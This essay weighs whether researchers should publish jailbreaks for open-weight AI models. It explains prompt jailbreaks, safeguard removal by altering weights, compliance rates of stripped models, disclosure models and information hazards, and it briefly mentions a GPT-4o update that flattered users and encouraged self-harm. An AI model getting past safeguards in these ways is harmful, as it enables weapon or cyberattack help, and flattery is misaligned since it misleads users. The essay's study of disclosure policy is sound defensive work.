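# Publishing Jailbreak Techniques for Open-Weight AI Models

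## What changes when a flawed model can no longer be patched

Developers build AI models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to help anyway. Academics, companies and hobbyists all look for jailbreaks, and whoever finds one has to decide whether to publish everything, publish part of it, tell only the developer, or keep quiet. Computer security has an established routine for this decision, which relies on the developer repairing the flaw before the public hears of it. But anyone can download and keep some of the most capable AI models, and the developer can't repair the copies people already have. Whether researchers should publish jailbreaks for those models, in how much detail and to whom, is unsettled.

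### Open-weight and hosted models

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. The operator of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users reach the model only through a website or a programming interface, so the operator can update it, filter it, log its use or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Their absence matters much less for misusing a model than for reproducing it, because the weights are the part a person needs in order to repurpose it, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan,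 Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes.

A company can host a model first and release its weights later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began serving its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. In between, British and American government evaluators tested the model and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Once a model's weights are released, other companies can run it too. Inference providers sell access to it as a service, and other companies build it into their own products. Anyone who runs someone else's open-weight model in a product or service is a downstream deployer.

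A developer who hosts a model can release its weights later, but cannot take them back afterwards. Both sides of the dispute over open weights agree on this. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open models whose signatories include Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees with parts of that letter but also writes that nobody can withdraw weights after release.

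Leading open-weight models are also capable enough to attract misuse. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

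### Safeguards and the two ways past them

Safeguards come in layers. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and this layer is part of the weights. They can also put filters around the model, often smaller AI systems called classifiers, that check its inputs and outputs. Operators can watch accounts for patterns of abuse and ban users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this layering as a core principle of risk management, though attackers can sometimes get through even when all the layers are in place. According to the previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

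An open-weight model loses most of these layers on download. A developer can ship filters with the weights, but a user who holds the model can trivially switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* nevertheless credits the filters with preventing accidents and stopping unsophisticated misuse. The training in the weights remains, and users can defeat it in two quite different ways.

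One kind of jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it should refuse. This leaves the model unchanged and can work on both hosted and open-weight models. The other kind is safeguard removal, in which someone alters the weights, by further training or direct editing, to produce a stripped model that no longer refuses. One family of these methods is commonly called "abliteration." Safeguard removal generally requires having the weights, although Casper and colleagues note that researchers have also shown related weaknesses in hosted services that let customers train a model further.

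A person who uses a prompt jailbreak has to repeat it in each conversation, and it may fail. A model stripped of its safeguards stays that way, and its maker can give it to people who could not have made it. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reports that his team put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models. Across the whole sample, the models fully refused 57 percent of the time, while two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. A model that complies may still not give competent help, and Hadley adds that stripping can measurably degrade a model's performance.

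### How coordinated disclosure works

Computer security has settled on coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first report a flaw to those who can fix it, then publish after a fix or an agreed delay. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, sets out how a software supplier should run this process.

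1. The finder reports the flaw privately, with a summary or a demonstration. The supplier replies, ideally within two or three business days, and works out how serious the flaw is.
2. The two sides agree on an embargo, the period during which they keep the flaw from the public. For flaws in language models, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication.
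3. The supplier develops a fix, or some other protection such as a changed configuration, and lets the finder check that it works.
4. The supplier and the finder publish. A good advisory covers the affected versions, the root cause, the severity, any signs of exploitation and the remedy.

An embargo works because the fix comes out before the details, so users can already protect themselves by the time attackers read about the flaw. But CISA warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw on their own. An embargo with many participants is also more likely to leak.

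The two alternatives are full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything at once without waiting for a fix, and non-disclosure, in which the finder publishes nothing. The argument for full disclosure is that attackers have every incentive to work out the details themselves, while busy defenders need to be given them. Lent and colleagues report that the security community has largely rejected secrecy because it is hard to maintain, creates false confidence and conflicts with open science. Most of that experience comes from software that someone could repair, though security researchers have also had to deal with devices that nobody could update.

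Something like the standard routine can work for a hosted AI model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) illustrates. Researchers at Amazon found a prompt jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9, 2026. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for all users because it could not check their nationalities in real time. Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. This was hardly an orderly embargo, and Anthropic's testing suggested that the jailbreak exposed little, because several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Still, the company could suspend the model, add a protection and restore it for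 all users.

### The step that fails

The third step, the fix, no longer works when a model's weights are open. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month at the time of the paper. It could publish a better model, but the copies already on other people's machines would not change.

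An update to an open-weight model helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it, as Tse and colleagues point out. Ordinary software has a similar problem, since plenty of people never install updates, but the owner of an unpatched web server is the likely victim of an attack and so has a reason to install the patch. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack runs their own copy and prefers it without the safeguard, so they won't update it, however diligent the developer is or however long the embargo lasts.

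This argument is strongest for safeguard removal, because the attacker works on their own copy of the model and there is no victim's copy to patch. It is weaker for prompt jailbreaks. If a bank runs an open-weight model as a customer assistant and some customers jailbreak it, the bank wants the safeguards to hold and will install a better version or a filter once told of the problem. Advance notice still protects deployers like this one, though it does nothing about private copies.

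Hosted models can also be hard to patch. Lent and colleagues stress that a few lines of code often cannot fix a flaw in an AI model, because the problem may run through the whole model and retraining may cost too much. A hosted model's "patch" is often a filter around a model that still has the flaw. Anthropic's new classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often than the old one did. But it applies to every user, including malicious ones, and an open-weight developer cannot impose a filter on everyone who runs the model.

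Without a fix, an embargo also has no natural end date. The delay can still help, but only people who have something useful to do with the extra time.

### Who can still act

Quite a few people can do something after a disclosure, even if none of them can recall the model.

- The developer can change its next model. The UK AI Security Institute reports joint research in which filtering harmful material out of the training data was more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards. The developer can also stop offering the flawed version and try to make it obsolete with a safer replacement, or decide not to release its next model's weights at all.
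- Hosting services and inference providers can put filters around the copies they run. Hadley argues that they should also carry out checks on customers who run stripped models at scale.
- Downstream deployers can add filters of their own or switch to another model, which Lent and colleagues consider relatively easy in most applications.
- Model repositories, the websites from which people download weights, can attach warnings or take files down. Halting downloads slows the spread of a model without undoing it.
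- Policymakers and government evaluators can use the finding when they judge future releases. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whereas the signatories of the NVIDIA letter warn against premature restrictions on open ones.

Lent and colleagues call it an open question how best to disclose risks in open models, "if at all". They advise making a best effort to alert the model's provider or the platform that hosts its files.

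A jailbreak found on one model may also work on others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that this is more likely when the jailbreak is strong on the original model and the two models represent inputs in similar ways. Some jailbreaks have carried over from open models to hosted ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) recounts earlier work in which prompts developed on two small open models succeeded more than 45 percent of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1, and more than 85 percent of the time on GPT-3.5. Those hosted models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The possibility of transfer still matters for disclosure, because a researcher who finds a prompt jailbreak on an open-weight model may also have found a flaw in a hosted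 service, which its operator can fix during an embargo. Coordinated disclosure may therefore make sense for the hosted service even where it achieves little for the open model.

### Levels of publication

Researchers can publish a lot or very little about a jailbreak, so it helps to separate six levels of disclosure, each of which gives readers more to work with than the last.

| Level | What becomes public | What it allows |
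|---|---|---|
| Existence | That someone can get past a given model's safeguards | Deployers and policymakers can stop relying on those safeguards |
| Class | The general family, such as prompts or changes to the weights | Defenders can tell which protections are relevant |
| Success rates | How often the technique works, and on which models | Deployers can compare models and judge urgency |
| Full description | Enough for a skilled reader to rebuild the technique | Other researchers can check the result and test defences; skilled attackers can rebuild it too |
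| Code or prompts | The working materials | Almost anyone with some technical skill can repeat the attack or test a defence |
| Altered weights | A stripped model, ready to run | Researchers can study the exact model; other people can use it with no knowledge of the technique |

How much each level of disclosure gives away depends on the technique. If a technique can be explained in a sentence, naming its class may reveal most of it, but someone with a full description of an intricate technique can still need weeks to get it working. A paper's artefacts are the materials behind it, such as code, prompts, datasets and altered weights. Researchers can also handle these separately through tiered access, publishing the finding openly and giving the sensitive artefacts only to vetted people.

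Lent and colleagues favour releasing code where appropriate, arguing that attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack, while defenders often will not. This is a good argument when defenders can use the code to fix something. It is less convincing for safeguard removal, because the people who gain most from working code may be those who want a model without safeguards.

Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, helps to show what each level of disclosure changes. It has four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily someone can obtain the technique. The first two depend mainly on the technique and the model, while the other two depend heavily on what researchers publish. A full description makes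 the technique easier to obtain. Working code also reduces the effort, and a public download of a model with its safeguards already removed eliminates most of the effort that remains. A later fix can reduce the danger on a hosted model, but the danger remains in downloaded copies of an open model.

How much this matters depends on attacker uplift, meaning what a publication lets attackers do that they couldn't do without it. ("Uplift" can also mean the help a model itself gives to someone misusing it.) Even releasing the code may add little if the technique already circulates on public forums or a competent person could rediscover it in an afternoon. If rediscovery would take a year, the same release gives attackers an extra year to use a flaw that nobody can remove from the copies they hold.

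## Theoretical models of when publishing a flaw reduces harm

A published jailbreak reaches both attackers and defenders, so its effect on harm depends on which side can do more with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging this. It applies to a piece of knowledge the international relations concept of "offence-defence balance", which means how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend.

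Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest versions for fear of misuse and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to rebuild and publish a version of GPT-2, pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several months. Shevlane and Dafoe complained that AI researchers were applying conclusions about software to AI without checking whether AI met the conditions those conclusions depend on.

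The framework's examples mostly involve AI used for deception, such as fake text and cloned voices. Jailbreaks of released weights are a different case, but each factor also applies to them.

### What attackers gain

Publishing a technique gives attackers nothing if they would have had it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Attackers may find the technique themselves or get it from one another, and released weights make both easier because attackers can experiment unobserved on private copies and share models whose safeguards they have removed. Counterfactual possession is therefore probably high for established methods of removing safeguards, but much less certain for a new technique that defeats a model built to resist tampering.

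Attackers also have to understand and apply what they read. They may not follow the research literature or understand it, and the publication may leave out details they need. A jailbreak alone is rarely enough to cause serious harm, because the attacker still needs a model with enough relevant knowledge and the skill and materials to act on its answers. But attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge for attacks, as when the design of a detection system helps someone evade it. A paper on hardening a model's refusals could similarly help people remove them.

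The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and its limits depend on what researchers publish. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had nearly found it themselves, while code or a model with its safeguards already removed extends the zone to less skilled teams.

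### What defenders gain

Defenders may already know about the problem too. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish publications that contain a defensive insight from those that only warn of a danger, and a warning is redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse that everyone knows about. Developers and policymakers already know that people can remove the safeguards from ordinary open-weight models, so they learn little from another demonstration. They learn more when someone does it to a model whose developer has advertised its resistance to tampering.

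Defenders then need to be able to use the finding, and enough of them have to work on it. Open weights help because an academic who reads about a flaw in an open-weight model can study that exact model, test a defence and publish the result without asking the developer for access.

But an effective solution also has to exist. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is "baked into the fundamentals" of a system or whether a superficial change would remove it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presents a new class of attacks on AI companies' deployed safeguards and says that no one-off patch will remove it because it exploits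 fundamental properties of classifiers. Still, the two companies affected had at least six weeks' notice, reproduced the attack and began work on mitigations. They could also look for the attack in their own traffic, which nobody can do for a model running on an attacker's computer.

Even a good fix helps only if it reaches the systems that need it. A website's operator can fix a flaw for all users at once, while fixing a flaw in physical locks requires thousands of owners to replace hardware. Released weights are even harder to fix than locks, because someone who has a model with its safeguards removed doesn't want them restored.

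Some defences don't involve the model. If people use jailbroken models to find holes in a web browser, the browser's maker can close the holes. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this approach works as well for social systems. They cite criminals who used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can change that habit in a few weeks. The share of harm that defenders can prevent after learning of a jailbreak therefore depends on both what people use the model for and whether anyone can repair it.

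### Why software norms may not carry over

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers will probably find many software flaws anyway, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. These points make a reasonable case for publishing once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

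For AI research, they tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. Three years later, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied the same framework to open release. It concluded that open-sourcing AI favours offence more than open-sourcing software does, but only tentatively, because so many factors affect the balance.

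Neither work quantifies the factors. Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately leave out the non-security benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories. Those benefits could make a publication worthwhile even if it increased misuse somewhat.

### Deadlines and the incentive to patch

In the standard economic model of disclosure timing, by Arora, Telang and Xu, a coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw secret and the software vendor decides when to release a patch. Immediate publication exposes users before a patch exists, but indefinite secrecy lets the vendor put off the work, and users suffer much of the harm from the delay. The best policy is a deadline long enough for the vendor to write a patch and short enough to make it hurry. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual 90-day limit, with a possible 30-day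 extension, to this reasoning.

Landolt and colleagues identify three conditions under which such an embargo works. Attackers must not already know the flaw. The vendor must patch it before attackers can rediscover it. And users must have time to install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an attack. They argue that AI is weakening all three conditions, because AI agents can find the same flaw cheaply and independently, and because turning a patch into an attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks.

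When weights have been released, the second condition fails for private copies. A deadline may still push the developer to improve its next model, but how long it should be then depends on the developer's training schedule.

Later models focus more on the users who have to install the patch. In one by Choi and colleagues, which Landolt and colleagues summarise, an update protects only the users who install it, while its release helps attackers find the flaw. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds an attacker who decides whether searching for unknown flaws is worth the effort. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is easy, since otherwise the announcement reveals a flaw the attacker would not have made the effort to find. According to Landolt and colleagues, Canann's result also requires that enough users patch. Easy AI-assisted searching would help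 to meet the first requirement for released weights, but it would not lead more users to patch.

### The argument from rediscovery

All of these models depend on how likely attackers are to find a flaw by themselves. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that this chance might be very low for software, and that publishing flaws might therefore do more harm than good even when a patch is available.

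Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher discloses it, attackers will exploit it on machines whose owners are slow to patch. Call the cost of this public exploitation P. If the researcher stays silent, there is no cost unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability r. In that case there is a period of secret exploitation, costing S, and then the flaw comes to light and the public phase follows as before. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

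r(S + P) > P.

If secret exploitation does a tenth as much damage as public exploitation, r has to exceed 91 percent. Rescorla thought S would usually be smaller, because few attackers take part in the secret phase and large-scale use would soon attract attention.

To estimate r, Rescorla asked whether researchers were using up the supply of flaws. If a program contains a limited number and people keep removing them, new discoveries should become rarer as the program ages, and any given flaw is likely to be found again. A steady rate of discovery would mean that the supply is effectively unlimited and that two people will seldom find the same flaw. Using a US government database, Rescorla found no significant decline in the rate of discovery for any of the four operating systems he examined. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.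 Even an analysis biased in favour of disclosure implied that half the flaws would remain undiscovered after about two and a half years.

Rescorla then granted that attackers might eventually find every flaw, but argued that later harm is still preferable to the same harm today. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the delay reduced the expected harm from eventual discovery by attackers to 89 percent of its full value. Disclosure would be worthwhile only if discovery by attackers was at least 12 percent more damaging than discovery by researchers, which Rescorla considered unlikely.

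Other security specialists, including Cramer (2004) in *Re: Paper announcement*, questioned the assumption that r was very low. In a mailing-list discussion, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were correlated with the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied there that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that hadn't received enough study. Simon's objection seems even stronger for jailbreaks, because researchers and attackers test the same few popular open-weight models and start from the same published methods.

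Releasing a model's weights affects the rest of Rescorla's argument in conflicting ways. He noted that faster patching would reduce P and make disclosure more attractive. Private copies of a model don't get patched, so P stays high for as long as the model is worth misusing, which strengthens the case for silence. But he also assumed that secret exploitation comes to light fairly quickly, because attackers leave traces on other people's machines. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and runs it at home may leave no trace of the jailbreak. The secret phase could then last for years, and a researcher's report might be the only warning policymakers get.

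The discounting argument is also weaker for open-weight models. Rescorla assumed that an intrusion does the same harm whenever it happens, but open-weight models improve from one release to the next. A technique that attackers discover in two years, if it still works, will apply to more capable models than it would today, which could cancel out the advantage of delay. Developers who learn of the technique sooner also have more time to prepare those later models.

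Rescorla's conclusion covered only the routine publication of new examples of known types of flaw. He thought research into new classes of vulnerability could well be worthwhile. His argument applies to minor variations on familiar jailbreaks, although these are also the findings that attackers are most likely to come up with themselves.

### A worked example

A simple model combines rediscovery with the defenders' ability to respond. It is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates of any real case. It has four quantities:

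- u is the harm that follows if attackers hold the technique, beyond what they can already do.
- q is the chance that they get it without the publication.
- f is the share of the harm that defenders remove once they know about the technique.
- b is the benefit to future models, measured in the same units as the harm.

If a researcher publishes, attackers have the technique for certain, defenders remove a share f of the harm, and future models benefit. The net harm is u(1 − f) − b. If the researcher stays silent, attackers get the technique with probability q and defenders have no warning, so the expected harm is qu. The researcher should publish if

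u(1 − f) − b < qu.

When b is zero, u cancels out and the rule is to publish if f and q add up to more than 1. Rescorla's rule has the same form. His total cost S + P corresponds to u, and the share of it that disclosure avoids, S/(S + P), corresponds to f.

| Illustrative case | u | q | f | b | Net harm if published | Expected harm if withheld | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchable software | 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 | 40 | Publish |
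| Released weights, rediscovery uncertain | 100 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | Withhold |
| Released weights, rediscovery almost certain | 100 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 | 90 | 95 | Publish |
| Released weights, large benefit to future models | 100 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 60 | 30 | 40 | Publish |
| Released weights, almost no added harm | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 | −3.2 | 0.8 | Publish |

The first two cases differ only in f, which is enough to reverse the answer. In the third, publishing is better because attackers will almost certainly have the technique anyway and the warning helps defenders at least a little. But if q were 0.85, withholding would be better, and few researchers could tell 0.85 from 0.95. If defenders could do nothing, so that f and b were both zero, publishing would never be better than withholding, however likely rediscovery was.

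In the last two cases, b can outweigh the lack of a patch. With u at 100, q at 0.4 and f at 0.1, publishing is better once b exceeds 50. If u is 2 instead, b only has to exceed 1. If u is zero, any benefit to future models justifies publishing, whatever the values of q and f. People may therefore agree about patches but disagree about publishing because they disagree about u, the attacker uplift expressed as harm.

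The model's most important omission is the option of a private report. It compares publishing with telling nobody, but a developer can often use a confidential report to improve its next model. Suppose that such a report would deliver 50 of the 60 units of benefit in the fourth case without leaking the technique. Expected harm would then be 40 − 50 = −10, compared with 30 from publishing. So b should count only the benefit that publication adds to a private report. That addition may be large if other developers and academics also need the finding, or if the developer ignores reports until they become public. Rescorla mentioned that the calculation for software also changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without disclosing it.

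The model also leaves out time, so rediscovery next week counts as no worse than rediscovery in five years. It uses a single average for u, although a small chance of catastrophe may deserve more weight than the certainty of many minor harms. It assumes that defenders learn nothing when attackers rediscover the technique, and the only benefit of publication it includes is safer models. It also treats its four quantities as independent, which they probably aren't. For instance, an unusually clever new attack may have a low q and a high u, but developers may also learn a lot from it.

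### Information hazards

The calculation above also treats publication as all or nothing, although a researcher can reveal that a technique exists and withhold the code. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) provides terms for this distinction. It defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues such risks but doesn't weigh them against the benefits of openness.

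A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Jailbreak code and altered weights are data hazards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a suitably prepared reader needs. Sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to start people working on it.

An adversary has many ways to do harm and has to work out which are worth trying. Pointing to an especially effective one increases the risk even if it is already public. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. This hazard partly answers the common argument that repeating published material can't hurt anyone.

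In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with existing attacks drawn from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Although none of the attacks were new, they raised the rate of unsafe responses from about 11 to 19 percent. Maple and colleagues published results for broad families of attack but withheld the prompts, templates and code, partly to limit the spread of useful techniques. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers could still see the evidence. An attacker can learn from the published results which families worked best, but would still have to find or recreate the withheld material. A company that runs one of these models can use the same results to decide what to defend against.

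To cover partial publication, the worked example can use a smaller rise in the attackers' chance of getting the technique. Suppose that for released weights, with u at 100, q at 0.4 and f at 0.1, naming only the class of attack raises that chance from 40 to 45 percent. If defenders can still remove a tenth of the harm, the expected harm is 0.45 × 90 = 40.5, compared with 40 for silence. A benefit of one unit would justify naming the class, whereas publishing everything would require a benefit of more than 50. Naming the class of attack can therefore be justified even when releasing the code is not.

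Secrecy also carries risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because people infer that a hidden idea must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. A researcher who announces a severe jailbreak and makes a show of refusing to describe it may attract more attackers than one who publishes a dry technical paper.

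### When any one of many people can publish

A researcher's estimates of these quantities may be wrong. Such errors matter more when several people hold the same finding, because any one of them can make it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group in this situation will act too often, even if every member wants only the common good, because the most optimistic member's judgment determines whether the group acts.

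In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error. Suppose that publishing is harmful, with a true value of −1, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging publication to be beneficial. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^N, where 0.84 is each person's chance of judging correctly. It is about 50 percent with four people and 97 percent with twenty, even if nobody is reckless or badly informed on average. The curse is worse for actions that nobody can undo, and publishing a jailbreak for weights that people have already downloaded is among the hardest kinds of publication to reverse.

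Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk that one person's misjudgment leads to publication. The people involved can share their evidence and reasoning, though this may be impossible when they don't know each other, or dangerous when the evidence itself is hazardous. Each person can also be more cautious, by asking what the finding is probably worth if everyone else has judged it too dangerous to publish. Under one set of assumptions, a person in a group of four should act only when the estimated value exceeds one standard deviation of the error, instead of whenever it is above zero. Or they can defer to a group decision, such as a majority vote or the rules of an existing institution. A researcher who can't consult the others can try to imagine how they would vote.

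The same problem can occur in reverse. If every co-author must agree to publish, or an employer can block publication, the most pessimistic person decides and useful findings may stay hidden. Whether a group publishes too much or too little depends on whether its rules let each member publish alone or veto publication.

The main objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it's "not at all clear" that following their principle would have made the past better, since dissidents and whistleblowers were often right when most of their peers disagreed. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues give two replies to the objection. The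 first is that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The second is that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount, whereas modern science gives prizes for originality and for being first. The second reply seems right for jailbreak research, where people build reputations by publishing.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually keep the problem under control. A chemist can send a doubtful drug candidate forward because later trials will catch dangerous side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has no such protection. With released weights, no one can correct a mistake after publication, so the protection has to come beforehand,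 for example from reviewers or colleagues.

The curse also makes q harder to estimate. Researchers often say that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should set this aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Suppose that attackers alone have a 40 percent chance of finding a technique, but ten research groups are close to it and each expects the others to publish. Each group may put q at 95 percent and conclude that its own paper makes little difference. If they all reason this way, the technique becomes public, even though the chance of attackers finding it would have stayed at 40 percent if every group had held back. But a single group can't make the others hold back, and if they are about to publish, its silence achieves little. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice is therefore easier for a conference or a large laboratory to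 follow than for a group acting alone, because a conference or laboratory can set one rule for many researchers.

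## Measurements of what followed the publication of software exploits

Whether to publish a flaw depends partly on how often attackers find such flaws on their own and how much harm defenders prevent once they know about them. Researchers have tried to measure both for software since the early 2000s. Most start from the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier, and compare the date a flaw became public with the dates when patches, attacks and code for exploiting it appeared. They can't randomly choose which flaws are published and which are kept secret, so their results are correlations.

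### Vendors and users

Supporters of disclosure deadlines assume that publicity makes vendors release patches faster. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, with the SecurityFocus database, and estimated the chance that a vendor with no patch yet would release one at any given moment. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, which complicates the result because severity may affect whether a finder goes public.

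The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted the share of flaws that remained unpatched over time, using data that the same four researchers had released on flaws from 2001 to 2003. The plot did not adjust for differences between the flaws, and it went against the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Both results could be right. If finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first, unadjusted data will make private reporting look more effective than it is. The estimate of two and a half times would then depend on how well it adjusts for severity.

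A patch also has to reach users. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of 10 common applications, found that typically no more than 14 percent of vulnerable computers had the patch when an exploit came out. When two applications shared flawed code, their patches could appear months apart. Patrick McDaniel and colleagues, who tracked attacks on 63 flaws in two years of internet traffic, concluded that coordinated disclosure works less well across diverse vendors than researchers had thought. The same difficulty applies to open-weight models, because many separate companies run copies and variants of one model.

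### Attacks before and after disclosure

It is harder to measure whether publication brings more attacks, because few people look for attacks on a flaw that is still secret. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate traffic, so almost anything that reaches them is an attack. They searched traffic from 14 honeypots, collected in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws. At the time, some of the flaws were secret, some were public without a patch, and some had a patch.

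Publishing a flaw raised attacks by an estimated 0.74 per computer per day, based on a comparison of changes over time between published flaws and flaws that stayed secret. A regression that held each flaw's fixed characteristics constant gave only 0.11. The estimated effect of patching an already public flaw was even less stable, with a fall of 0.48 attacks a day in the simple comparison, a rise of 0.17 in the regression, and a fall again after accounting for the time since publication and patching. This instability isn't surprising, since attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws. The honeypots, or decoy computers, recorded attempts and not successful break-ins, and would have missed attacks aimed at particular organisations.

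Attackers took an average of 40 days to start targeting a flaw published without a patch, but 16 days when the patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers both learn from patches and expect many users to be slow to install them.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, found a way to detect past attacks that had gone unnoticed. The security company Symantec had records of programs downloaded on 11 million computers, including malicious ones it couldn't yet recognise. Once Symantec had linked a file to a particular flaw, the researchers could look up when the file first appeared. Among flaws disclosed from 2008 to 2011, they identified 18 that attackers had used before disclosure, known as "zero-day" flaws. Eleven of these had not previously been listed as zero-days.

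The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average and up to 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. These findings fit Rescorla's assumption that secret exploitation does much less damage than public exploitation, at least if damage is proportional to the number of attacks. The long duration of the secret attacks fits less well with his assumption that secret exploitation soon comes to light.

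Disclosure probably didn't cause all of that rise. Someone may disclose a flaw because attacks on it have grown large enough to notice, and the study had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. The method also missed about eight known zero-days a year, including some used in targeted attacks, where the harm to each victim may be unusually large.

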